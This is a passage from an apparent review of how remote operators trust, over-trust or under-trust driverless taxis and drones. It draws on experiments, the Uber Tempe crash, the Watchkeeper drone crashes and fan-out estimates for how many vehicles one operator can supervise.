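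False alarms do not always do more harm than misses, however. In two experiments with 12 student pilots each, Wickens and Colcombe had the pilots follow a moving target while watching a cockpit display for aircraft on a collision course. The basic alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other, where its threshold was lower. The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, and they followed the target more accurately. They were about a second slower to respond to conflicts, but only in some conditions.

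About 70 per cent of the lower-threshold alerts in that experiment were true, compared with 56 per cent in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group. This may help explain the different results, although the tasks also differed, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully account for the size of the improvement. They warned against extending their result to rare events, for which most alerts would be false, and serious trouble with a driverless taxi is rare.

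How hard an alert is to check may also matter. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cautions that most of the experiments in which false alarms did more harm than misses used difficult detection tasks. In an earlier experiment that Müller cites, misses and false alarms on easy tasks had similar effects on trust. An operator with sharp video of an empty street can dismiss a false alert at a glance, but might need half a minute to check the same alert in fog.

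### Recent tests with drivers and remote monitors

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) tested warnings with real dashcam footage. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard, and the drivers had to indicate whether it was on the left or the right. In the part with warnings, beeps accompanied 80 per cent of the clips. Despite the missing warnings, the beeps helped drivers respond faster, by roughly 400 milliseconds when they came half a second before the hazard.

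The second experiment introduced false alarms. Another 48 drivers watched clips, only half of which contained a hazard. The beeps were right about whether a clip contained a hazard in 80 per cent of clips for one group and 50 per cent for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. Song and Wolfe concluded that drivers can tolerate missing or badly timed warnings but ignore warnings once some are false alarms.

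That conclusion fits the drone experiments, but false alarms were not the only change. The second experiment introduced clips without hazards, and people had to decide whether there was a hazard before saying where it was. They found and located about 92 per cent of the hazards anyway, so warnings could not have helped much. They were also watching short clips with their full attention, unlike an operator several hours into a shift.

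Song and Wolfe also discuss earlier research that distinguishes false alarms from unnecessary ones. If a warning sounds because a pedestrian steps towards the kerb and then stops, a driver can see why it sounded, and such warnings reduce compliance less than warnings with no apparent cause. Similarly, the reason a driverless taxi sends with its request may help the operator tell a reasonable precaution from a fault.

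The closest recent evidence on remote operators comes from a simulation in which people monitored several driverless cars at once. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports that participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help and held back 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. These figures suggest high compliance and fairly high reliance, but the experiment did not compare the effects of false and missed requests. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so with remote operators of cars, so predictions about them must draw on studies of pilots, students and drivers.

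### Vehicles that ask too often or too rarely

The taxi example shows how false alarms might change the best threshold. Suppose that each failure to help a taxi counts as 100 units of harm, and each false alert counts as 1 unit because it takes up an operator's time. If operators act on every true alert, the total harm is 100 + 98 = 198 units with the low threshold and 600 + 10 = 610 with the high one, so a designer who assumes they do would choose the low threshold.

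Suppose that false alerts lead operators to miss 5 of the 19 true ones. The low threshold then costs 600 + 98 = 698 units, which makes it worse than the high threshold if operators still act on every alert at the high threshold. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company choosing a threshold has to test the software and also measure what its operators do after weeks of using the alert.

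Frequent requests can cause delays even when operators trust them completely. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

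The backlog arose because staff had too many requests to handle promptly, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that they had begun to ignore them. In the roadworks simulation described earlier, Colley and colleagues found that vehicles went without attention longest, on average, when one person had four requests to handle. A company that looked only at response times could mistake this kind of backlog for a loss of compliance.

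Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, then announced an update to help them cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the update makes the cars send operators fewer requests, it effectively raises the threshold for requesting help. That would shorten the queue in the next power cut, but a car might also cross when an operator would have told it to wait. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often operators' answers had changed what a car did.

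The effects of too many or too few requests also depend on the operator's role. Someone who monitors a fleet can respond to misses by checking more often on vehicles that haven't requested help, as the student pilots did with their gauges, but this leaves less attention for the rest of the work. A remote assistant who only answers requests can't do this and may never hear about a miss. Misses would therefore not change the assistant's behaviour, and the company would have to find them in its records of crashes and stranded vehicles.

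An assistant who gets too many unnecessary requests may not be able to ignore them, since each one can leave a taxi waiting, but could answer them carelessly. If 98 of every 117 requests need only permission to continue, an assistant might start giving it before studying the video. Waymo's software also resolves most of its requests before anyone replies, so assistants could learn that waiting a little does no harm. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

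Companies could use their own records to measure compliance by how long operators who are free to answer take to open the video after a request, and reliance by how often operators open the cameras of vehicles that have not sent one. Tesla says its operators cannot connect to a car at will, so its records could show only compliance.

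## Late and missed interventions from too much trust

An operator who rarely looks at vehicles that haven't requested help may trust the software too much. Over-trust can delay an intervention because the operator checks less often, notices a problem later, explains away the first sign of it, or approves the software's plan without checking it for faults. Tiredness, distraction and poor video can lead to the same behaviour, so a late intervention isn't proof of over-trust.

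### How over-trust delays an intervention

Suppose someone monitors a driverless taxi by glancing at its video at regular intervals. The taxi heads for freshly poured concrete that its software has mistaken for ordinary road, and the danger is visible for 8 seconds. An operator who looks every 10 seconds has an 80 per cent chance of looking during that time, while one who trusts the software more and looks every 40 seconds has a 20 per cent chance. If the taxi had instead stopped on a tram line and stayed there, both operators would eventually notice, but their next glance would come after an average of 5 seconds for the first and 20 for the second.

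An operator can also see a warning sign and not act on it. Suppose a taxi brakes oddly, and a taxi in trouble is ten times as likely to do this as one driving normally. An operator who thought beforehand that 1 taxi in 100 was in trouble should now put the chance at about 9 per cent, while a more trusting operator who thought it was 1 in 1,000 should put it at about 1 per cent. If the threshold for intervening is 3 per cent, as in the earlier example, the first operator intervenes and the second decides that the taxi is just driving cautiously. Another independent sign of the same strength would raise the more trusting operator's estimate to about 9 per cent. They would then intervene, but later than they should have if the true figure was 1 in 100.

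Over-trust can also affect how an operator judges a plan. Automation bias is the tendency to treat the automation's solution as correct and to disregard, or not look for, evidence against it. For example, a remote assistant who receives a proposed path round a double-parked van might check that the path clears the van and approve it without looking for cyclists.

Each of these lapses can also have causes other than too much trust, and the remedy depends on the cause. Showing operators the software's past mistakes might correct over-trust, but it wouldn't sharpen blurred video or shorten a queue of requests. Researchers have to vary trust while keeping the vehicles and the task the same to isolate its effect.

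### Changing trust before a mission

Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, ran an experiment with 48 students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aged 18 to 32. Each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, during two 20-minute missions. The vehicles searched an area of land and water for hidden targets and then tracked them. A scheduling program assigned tasks to the vehicles. Participants couldn't send a specific vehicle to a location, but they could add search tasks and ask the program for a new schedule.

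The program was competent but not ideal. It covered 56.2 per cent of the area when the operator went along with it, while participants averaged 63.0 per cent. Intervening was therefore usually worthwhile, and an operator who trusted the program too much risked covering less of the area.

After their training, one group read six favourable comments about the program from earlier users, another read six unfavourable ones, and a third read none. Participants rated their trust every two minutes during the missions. Ratings were 24 per cent higher in the group that read favourable comments than in the group that read unfavourable ones. The unfavourable comments didn't significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing, so most of the difference came from the favourable comments raising it. On a longer questionnaire at the end of the experiment, trust didn't differ significantly between the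 three groups.

*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) reports that frequent video-game players tended to over-trust the automation, and that those primed to trust it less covered 10 per cent more area than those primed to trust it more. Across all 48 people in the study, the priming made no difference to the area covered.

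Among the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week, the five who had read unfavourable comments covered 66.0 per cent of the area on average, and the six who had read favourable ones covered 59.6 per cent. If the comments had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 9 times in 100. Clare also looked closely at gamers only after finding that they worked differently and were unevenly spread across another part of the experiment. The more subgroups a researcher examines, the more likely one is to show a difference by chance. The abstract's statement that priming had a "substantial impact on system performance" is therefore too strong.

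The gamers' behaviour fits the idea that over-trust leads to too few interventions. Those who had read unfavourable comments asked for new schedules more often and added more search tasks. Among the other 30 participants, the comments changed how much trust people reported but not what they did, so making operators more wary might not change how often they step in.

Lower trust may also have hurt performance. Operators destroyed a target by mistake in 14 missions, 11 of them in the group that had read unfavourable comments. This group was also much slower to answer two of the messages that arrived during the missions. Clare suggests that they had less attention to spare and may have missed an instruction about when to fire.

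Clare also compared the 17 missions that covered the most ground with the 15 that covered the least. Operators in the least successful missions tended to start with more trust and lose it during the mission. Clare interprets this as a sign that they learned the program's limits too late to catch up. If so, this is a good example of late intervention, but poor results could also have caused the fall in trust.

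### Why a brief warning worked better than a constant display

In their drone experiment, Okamura and Yamada let people get used to reliable automation and then made it less reliable. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could leave the inspection to the drone or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened and the drone's reliability fell to 50 per cent. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed its reliability throughout.

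According to the instructions, people who inspected by hand were right about 75 per cent of the time. During the storm, those who inspected by hand were right about 86 per cent of the time, so they should have stopped using the drone's inspection. Of the 194 people who took part online, 116 got far enough for the analysis. The other 78 flew off the route and ran out of time.

Four groups received a warning cue just after choosing the automatic inspection during the storm, if they had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. One group saw a red warning triangle and another heard a falling tone. A third saw a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea", and a fourth saw a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state. The fifth group had only the indicator. The storm figures here cover the six checkpoints from the tenth onwards:

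| Cue | People | Inspected by hand before the storm | Inspected by hand during the storm | Correct during the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People given no cue shifted only slightly towards manual inspection, and the change was not statistically significant. All four groups given cues shifted significantly, but only those given the written warning inspected significantly more manually than the group without a cue. They were also significantly better at telling damaged road from sound road. Differences in the overall share of correct inspections were not significant.

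The change in behaviour is large enough to explain the better results. If a person is right 86 per cent of the time by hand and the drone is right half the time, a person who does 22 per cent of the inspections and leaves the rest to the drone would get about 58 per cent correct overall. Someone who did 63 per cent would get about 73 per cent correct. These figures are close to the actual results with no cue and with the written warning, respectively. Even with the written warning, people left more than a third of the storm inspections to a drone that did little better than guessing.

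Okamura and Yamada explain the difference by the steps people must take between seeing information and acting on it. The indicator showed that the drone had become less reliable, but people still had to work out that they could now do better themselves and apply this to their next choice. A cue appeared only immediately after a poor choice, so people could more easily connect it with what they were doing. The written warning also mentioned the choice itself, while the other cues signalled only that something was wrong. The sound of the drone and the storm may also have masked the tone.

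The constant display might have worked if the storm had lasted longer. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants would then have learned what the indicator meant, and earlier experiments had found such displays helpful. A remote operator who sees the same indicator on every shift might learn what it means or stop noticing it.

Over-trust may not be the only reason people kept using the drone. They had a time limit of eight and a half minutes, and the researchers expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10. Some people might have known the drone was doing badly and used it anyway to finish on time. The written warning also comes close to an instruction, so people may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone. The experiment recorded what people chose, but not what they believed, so it can't rule out either explanation.

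This kind of cue also requires knowing when the automation is doing worse than the operator would. In the simulator, the researchers knew this because they set the drone's reliability. A taxi's software might be able to detect that heavy rain is degrading its cameras and warn the operator, but if it has mistaken wet concrete for road, it has detected no problem that would trigger a warning.

In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada describe a similar experiment with 70 people, in which a simple cue helped both those who trusted the drone too much and those who trusted it too little.

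### Tired, bored or short of information

A two-hour simulation with 131 psychology students did not support the plausible idea that tired operators leave more to the automation, which would make fatigue look like over-trust. Each student supervised four drones during a deliberately uneventful mission. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked tanks as enemy targets, and the student had to authorise or refuse a strike after checking whether it had marked friendly ones. The software's recommendations were right 87 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other.

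Over the two hours, the students became much less engaged, but they also accepted the software's recommendations on this task less often, especially when it was unreliable. They relied on it more than its accuracy justified at the beginning and less than it justified by the end. Students with the less reliable software also made more mistakes on this task from about 45 minutes into the mission until the last 15 minutes, when they recovered. An investigator who saw only those mistakes might blame over-trust, even though the students were relying on the software less than before.

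One explanation is that tired people ignore recommendations to save the effort of checking them. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, suggest this as a reason for a related result among 22 US Army drone operators. The operators spent an hour in a flight simulator searching a busy area for a person, while an aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, which they had to confirm or rule out. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of them and 70 per cent accurate for the rest.

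Wilson and colleagues tried to create one group with high trust and one with low trust, using a method that later experiments could reuse. The attempt failed, because two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Some individual answers did differ, and operators with the more accurate aid, for example, were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were unsure. The study also recruited fewer than the planned 34 people, partly because of the pandemic.

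The operators may not have needed to form much of an opinion about the aid, since they had to check each alert themselves anyway. Still, 11 operators worked for an hour with an aid that was wrong three times in ten and reported about as much trust as colleagues with a more reliable one. Researchers therefore need to measure trust directly, because they can't assume that operators will trust a less reliable system less.

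Most of these operators took part in the evening, after working for more than 12 hours. In a further analysis, the most tired operators trusted the accurate aid more, and the inaccurate aid less, than their less tired colleagues did. This suggests that fatigue can make people more sensitive to an aid's errors, but the analysis split 22 people by two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue, so each group had fewer than four people on average.

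Missing information can also make an operator appear to trust a system. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), the Swedish research institute RISE and the truck maker Scania had 15 Scania employees look after ten simulated trucks for about an hour and a half. The participants kept the trucks evenly spaced between two depots and dealt with problems such as a bathtub blocking the road and a truck whose sensors couldn't determine whether it was safe to drive through a puddle.

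One participant who drove a truck remotely with a narrow view of the road felt they had to trust the system to keep going, although they would have preferred more information. By the definitions used here, this is dependence rather than trust, because the participant went ahead without being convinced that the system would perform well. A wider view would probably have helped more than teaching the participant about the system's limits. However, this was one person's comment, and the study didn't measure trust.

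Several participants also missed incoming alerts. The most prominent alerts disappeared after a few seconds, to avoid distracting people from other tasks, and remained only in lists elsewhere on the screen. Some participants said they were bored even in this short session. Either the brief display or boredom could explain a missed alert without over-trust. Andersson and colleagues suggest more noticeable alerts that the operator has to confirm.

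A heavy workload can have a similar effect. One of Clare's participants wrote that "if there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust" the scheduling program. Clare points out that the participant may have handed over work because they were overloaded, even though they called it trust.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The supervisor sat in the driver's seat, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a direct view of the road, so the crash is a historical comparison for remote operation rather than an example of it. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed record of what the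 supervisor did.

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in this situation and to leave the response to the supervisor. But the alert sounded only about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, so a supervisor who waited for it would have reacted too late.

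The supervisor had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and records showed that it was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet showing information from the driving software. A camera showed that she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up 5 seconds later, after the car had travelled about 100 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

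The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the supervisor failed to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It ruled out fatigue and impairment by alcohol or drugs. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is the tendency to monitor automation less closely when it usually works. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about this risk.

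Some of the evidence fits over-trust. The supervisor had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which could have led her to expect another uneventful trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control within 3 seconds. She failed when there was no alert, as one would expect of someone who assumed that the lack of an alert meant all was well.

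However, the NTSB had no measure of her trust. She may have known that the software could miss a pedestrian and watched the programme anyway because she was bored or thought nobody would check. Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed what its supervisors were doing, and it had stopped using a second person in each car. The report is strong evidence that she was distracted and reasonable evidence that she was complacent, but it doesn't establish that she overestimated the software.

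After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring supervisors' attention in real time. These measures could help whether a supervisor looks away because of over-trust, boredom or a phone. An operations centre could use them for people who must watch a vehicle continuously, but the measures would do little for a remote assistant who isn't expected to look at a vehicle until it requests help.

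## Unnecessary interventions from too little trust

An operator who watches a vehicle closely can step in when the software would have managed alone. This is under-trust if they do so because they underestimate the software. But operators may also step in because they can't see why a vehicle has stopped, or because they would rather waste a minute than leave a passenger stranded.

### What a needless intervention costs

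Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped at the kerb while a passenger slowly loads suitcases. An operator who sees only the road ahead decides the taxi is stuck and takes over. This starts a full session like those Wolf and Diermeyer describe, in which giving the instruction alone may take half a minute. If the passenger closes the boot after ten seconds, the taxi could have left before the operator finished.

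A needless takeover can also block a road. Operators usually take over from a standstill, so taking over a moving taxi would normally mean stopping it first. On a street with one lane in each direction, the traffic behind it has to stop too. Meanwhile, a taxi that does need help, such as one stuck on a tram line, has to wait until the operator is free.

Every intervention is also a chance to make a mistake. If operators make an error in 2 per cent of interventions, 1,000 needless ones produce about 20 avoidable errors. DroneXL (2021) describes an extreme case from a night-time police search for a missing person in West Sussex in June 2020. The pilot repeatedly pressed a flashing warning on the drone's controller to clear it, unaware that this would switch off all four motors. The drone fell about 25 metres into a pond. The pilot had about six hours' experience and seems to have misunderstood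 the controls, so this isn't evidence of under-trust, but it shows how an unnecessary input can bring down a working aircraft.

Intervening can also keep operators from finding out that they did not need to. If the taxi drives off soon after the operator steps in, the operator may think the intervention worked, when the taxi left because the passenger had just got in.

### The Coventry experiment

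The Bogg and Birrell simulation mentioned earlier is the most direct study of needless interventions by people monitoring driverless cars. Its 24 participants were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). Each completed four 15-minute trials, watching three, five, seven or nine cars at once. Each car appeared as a video of a drive around a simulated Coventry, and all the videos shared one 50-inch screen.

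The participants had to spot cars that had stopped driving themselves or got stuck, and assign them to another, hypothetical operator. They did not steer or advise the cars.

The cars stopped for about 20 seconds on average. Stops at traffic lights, in congestion, for pedestrians and for passengers getting in or out needed no help, and Bogg and Birrell call these distractors. About once every ten minutes, each car also made a stop designed to prompt an intervention. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average. In some, the car requested help. In others, it stayed put after the light turned green, got boxed in at a junction or stopped without giving a reason.

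Participants could see the view from the front of each car and a stopwatch showing how long it had been stationary. A text message gave the reason for the stop, such as congestion, and added whether the car needed help or might need it. The border around each video also changed colour:

| Border | What participants learned it meant |
|---|---|
| Green | The car is not stationary |
| Amber | The car has stopped, probably temporarily |
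| Red | The car may have stopped permanently |

The border turned amber when a car had stood still for 10 seconds, which happened in about 68 per cent of stops. To test this alert, Bogg and Birrell left it out of one car's final stop in each trial, even though the car stood still for much longer than 10 seconds. For each participant, half of these stops called for an intervention.

Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more cars in trouble. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.002). However, each participant saw only four altered stops, two of each kind, so one decision could change their intervention rate for that kind from 0 to 50 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

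Bogg and Birrell then looked at every needless intervention in the experiment:

| Reason for the stop | Share of needless interventions | Average length of such stops |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 s |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 s |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 s |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 s |

These are shares of a total, so they also depend on how often each kind of stop occurred. But longer stops were clearly more likely to lead to an intervention. Distractors that led to one lasted 30.4 seconds on average, compared with 18.9 seconds for distractors in general. The correlation between the length of a stop and the chance of an intervention was 0.828, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in length could account for about 69 per cent of the variation in that chance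 between stops.

Time may not have been the only reason people intervened, because passenger stops were both the longest stops and the ones where the forward camera showed the least of what was going on. A fairer test would be to show people the same passenger stop at several different lengths.

The car's message influenced participants more than the stopwatch or the border did, which is why, as noted earlier, they acted on 92 per cent of requests and held back in 94 per cent of stops without one. Some cars that needed help never requested it, so the second figure doesn't measure correct restraint. Interventions without a request were rare, at 6 per cent, but at that rate a fleet that made 10,000 stops a day without requesting help would still have 600 interventions.

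### Whether the participants distrusted the cars

Bogg and Birrell attribute the needless interventions partly to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting even when waiting would work at least as well. A standard example is a goalkeeper who dives for a penalty when standing still would give a better chance of a save. An operator with action bias might hand over a stationary car because this feels more responsible than watching it.

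The other part of their explanation is that an unresolved event, such as a stopped car, creates an uncomfortable tension that holds the operator's attention until the car moves or someone deals with it. They call this the Zeigarnik effect, though the name usually means that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found no such memory advantage, but they did find that people tend to resume interrupted tasks. That tendency fits the Coventry explanation better, though an operator watching a stopped car has not had a task of their own interrupted.

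Remote operators don't always show action bias either. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes a conversational system that listens and responds to a person. In pilot experiments, a remote operator could take over whenever the conversation seemed to be breaking down. Nearly half of the operators never did, even during long silences. The researchers suggested that social norms might have stopped them from interrupting, and later added a prompt to take over.

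People may have held back in one experiment because interrupting a stranger is awkward, and stepped in too readily in the other because handing over a simulated car delayed no passenger and took up no colleague's time. The Coventry participants may therefore have intervened more often than staff in a real operations centre would.

The experiment apparently didn't measure trust, so it can't show whether under-trust was involved. The main report on it, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), lists performance, workload, situation awareness and decision-making as its measures. It also reports that people watching only three cars tended to hand them over unnecessarily, but spare attention could explain this as easily as distrust. Participants were generally willing to follow the cars' messages, which is some evidence against broad distrust.

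One participant did describe losing trust during a stop. As time passed without new information, this person began to doubt that the stop was deliberate and to suspect a malfunction. The lack of information caused this loss of trust, and seeing the passenger at the door would probably have reversed it.

Leaving out the amber alert may also have given participants a good reason to intervene. They had learned that green meant the car was not stationary. If the border stayed green while the stopwatch ran and the video showed a stationary car, the obvious conclusion was that the car had not registered its stop. Handing over a car with an apparent fault is reasonable, and participants could have done so without action bias or earlier distrust. They took 13 seconds on average to respond to potential problems, according to Coventry University, so many of them would have been deciding at about the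 time they expected the border to change.

The altered stop was also always the car's last. Participants had spent most of the trial learning what normally happened, so the missing alert would have stood out. They may also have been getting impatient, and the design can't separate these two explanations.

It also made sense to be more suspicious of longer stops, because the stops that needed help in this experiment were longer. Suppose that 1 stop in 20 needs help, and that half of those stops last more than 40 seconds, compared with 5 per cent of harmless ones. The chance that a car needs help is then 5 per cent when it stops and about 34 per cent if it is still there after 40 seconds. An operator who becomes more likely to step in over those 40 seconds is responding correctly to the length of the stop.

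Even perfectly calibrated trust can produce many needless interventions when a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose leaving a broken-down taxi unattended is 100 times as bad as handing over a working one. By the cost rule introduced earlier, and ignoring operator error, the operator should hand over any taxi with more than a 1 per cent chance of having broken down. If they correctly believe that 2 per cent of long stops at the kerb are breakdowns, they should hand over every taxi that stops there for a long time. Of these handovers, 49 out of 50 will be unnecessary, but teaching the operator to trust the software more would make their decisions worse.

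A company could separate these causes by asking operators how likely a car is to need help before they decide whether to intervene, then comparing their answers with what happened. Estimates that were consistently too high would indicate under-trust. If an operator's estimate dropped as soon as they saw video from inside the car, they had lacked information. An operator whose estimates were accurate but who still intervened would be weighing the consequences, correctly or not. Ayoub and colleagues did part of this with drivers by creating distrust before the test and measuring stated trust separately from choices, but the Coventry experiment did neither.

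### Reassurance and its price

Bogg and Birrell recommend telling operators more about what the car is doing. They think the amber alert reassured participants that the car was aware of its situation, so waiting felt acceptable. This fits the definition of amber, which described the stop as probably temporary. They also call the alert a "double-edged sword", because it discouraged people from stepping in when the car needed help.

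This side effect is unsurprising given how the alert worked. The border turned amber after 10 seconds, whether the stop was harmless or serious. It therefore did little to help participants tell the two apart, and mainly made them more willing to wait.

The alert's overall benefit depends on how many needless interventions it prevents and how many necessary ones. Suppose a fleet makes 100 long stops, 10 of which need help. Without the alert, operators intervene in 9 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. With it, they intervene in 8 of the 10 and 9 of the 90. The alert has prevented nine needless interventions but left one more car without help, so it is worth having only if leaving that car stuck does less harm than the nine interventions would. A company would need to replace these invented figures with its own measurements before adding such an alert.

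A message about the passenger could work better because it would depend on what was happening. "Passenger loading luggage" would appear when someone was at the boot, but not if the taxi had stopped for no reason. Some participants suggested this kind of update themselves, or a camera inside the car. These messages would help most with passenger stops, which caused over half of the needless interventions.

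Coventry University reports that participants valued clear and timely information but found too many messages distracting, and suggests that sound or voice alerts might work better. Spoken updates from nine cars could be just as distracting, so a company might send an update only when a stop has lasted unusually long for its type.

Bogg and Birrell propose, more boldly, that a car send a confirming message while it is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain, so that silence prompts the operator to look. This would also draw attention to a car whose messaging had failed. But operators would have to notice a missing message, which is harder than noticing a new one, especially across a large fleet. A car that had misclassified wet concrete as road would also keep sending confirmations. Participants in the experiment acted on nearly all explicit requests, so replacing even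 a tentative request with silence would be risky.

### The Watchkeeper crashes

A Watchkeeper drone, tail number WK050, crashed in Wales on 13 June 2018 because its pilot intervened. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted report on the crash after a freedom of information request. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes the report's main findings.

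The drone was landing automatically at West Wales Airport when it touched down beyond the planned point and veered to the right. Its computer did not detect that it had landed, so near the end of the runway the drone aborted the landing, powered up its engine and climbed. When it was 40 feet (12 metres) up, the pilot cut the engine. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

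The Ministry's report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". It added that if the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its go-around, a standard climb away from a failed landing, and could then have made another approach. The crash is therefore an unusually clear case of a needless and harmful intervention.

This is a much less clear case of under-trust. The pilot had just seen the drone land in the wrong place, leave its line and then accelerate, which was good reason to trust it less. They may have thought it was out of control, or not realised it had begun a go-around. Or they may have decided to cut the engine while the drone was still on the ground, but acted a moment too late. The quoted findings establish what the pilot did and what would otherwise have happened, but not what the pilot believed.

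The engine cut was also hard to undo. A taxi stopped needlessly can usually continue a minute later, but a pilot who cuts the engine at 40 feet has no time to reverse the decision. Letting the drone climb would have given the crew time to work out what was wrong. Instead, the cut sent an unpowered aircraft across a road, less than a mile from a school holding its sports day, although ending a flight early can sometimes protect people on the ground.

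An earlier Watchkeeper also crashed after its crew intervened, but they had a stronger reason to do so. In November 2015, WK006 failed twice to land at Boscombe Down airfield, and the crew then selected its "master override". The drone's own systems flew it into the runway with its nose pointing 35 degrees down. The headline of The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) attributes the crash to the software. After two failed landings, it would be unfair to call the override needless.

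Criticism of the Watchkeeper programme suggests another possible explanation for the 2018 crash. In Janes's coverage of the official inquiries into two crashes in 2017, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised the Ministry and the manufacturer, Thales, for making too little use of simulation and for giving crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". If WK050's pilot misread what the drone was doing, a clear indication that a go-around had begun and simulator practice with go-arounds would probably have helped more than assurances that the drone was reliable.

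## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

The pilot of WK050 had to understand only one aircraft. An operator who supervises several driverless taxis has to work out what each one is doing, often seconds after turning away from another. Operators can get this wrong even when their trust in the taxis is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose an operator knows that the software handles 98 of every 100 stops without help. The operator still doesn't know which two taxis are in trouble. Finding them requires checking individual vehicles, which takes time and attention, so an overloaded operator will skip some checks.

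### Joining a scene midway

In the most widely used account of situation awareness, Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator might see a cyclist behind a double-parked van, realise from the van's open doors that it will be there for a while, and expect the cyclist to swing out round it.

A remote operator who opens a driverless taxi's video feed starts with no knowledge of the situation. They have to work out where the taxi is, which way the camera points, what the taxi was trying to do, why it stopped and how other traffic is moving.

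Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds. In some experiments, drivers in Level 3 cars took back control in about 3 to 8 seconds, but they were already in the traffic and had probably noticed some of it.

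Operators understand a problem much faster when the vehicle gives a clear reason for requesting help. In field trials that Scholtz and colleagues reported in 2004, operators helped semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. They took around 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it couldn't identify the problem. The times may be quite different for city taxis, but the gap of more than two minutes is far longer than any network delay.

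Operators can also be mistaken about a scene. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned a robot's camera 90 degrees to the left for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. The operator thought the camera was still facing forward and drove the robot into the crowd. Better-calibrated trust in the robot would not have prevented the mistake.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the largest number of vehicles that one operator can control effectively. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe the two quantities that people use to estimate it. Neglect time, N, is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time, I, is how long the operator has to spend with it to restore or maintain that performance. The usual estimate is

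fan-out = N/I + 1

Suppose a taxi can drive for 10 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes the operator 30 seconds. After helping one taxi, the operator has 600 seconds before that taxi needs help again. That is enough time to help 600/30 = 20 others, so one operator can supervise 21 taxis.

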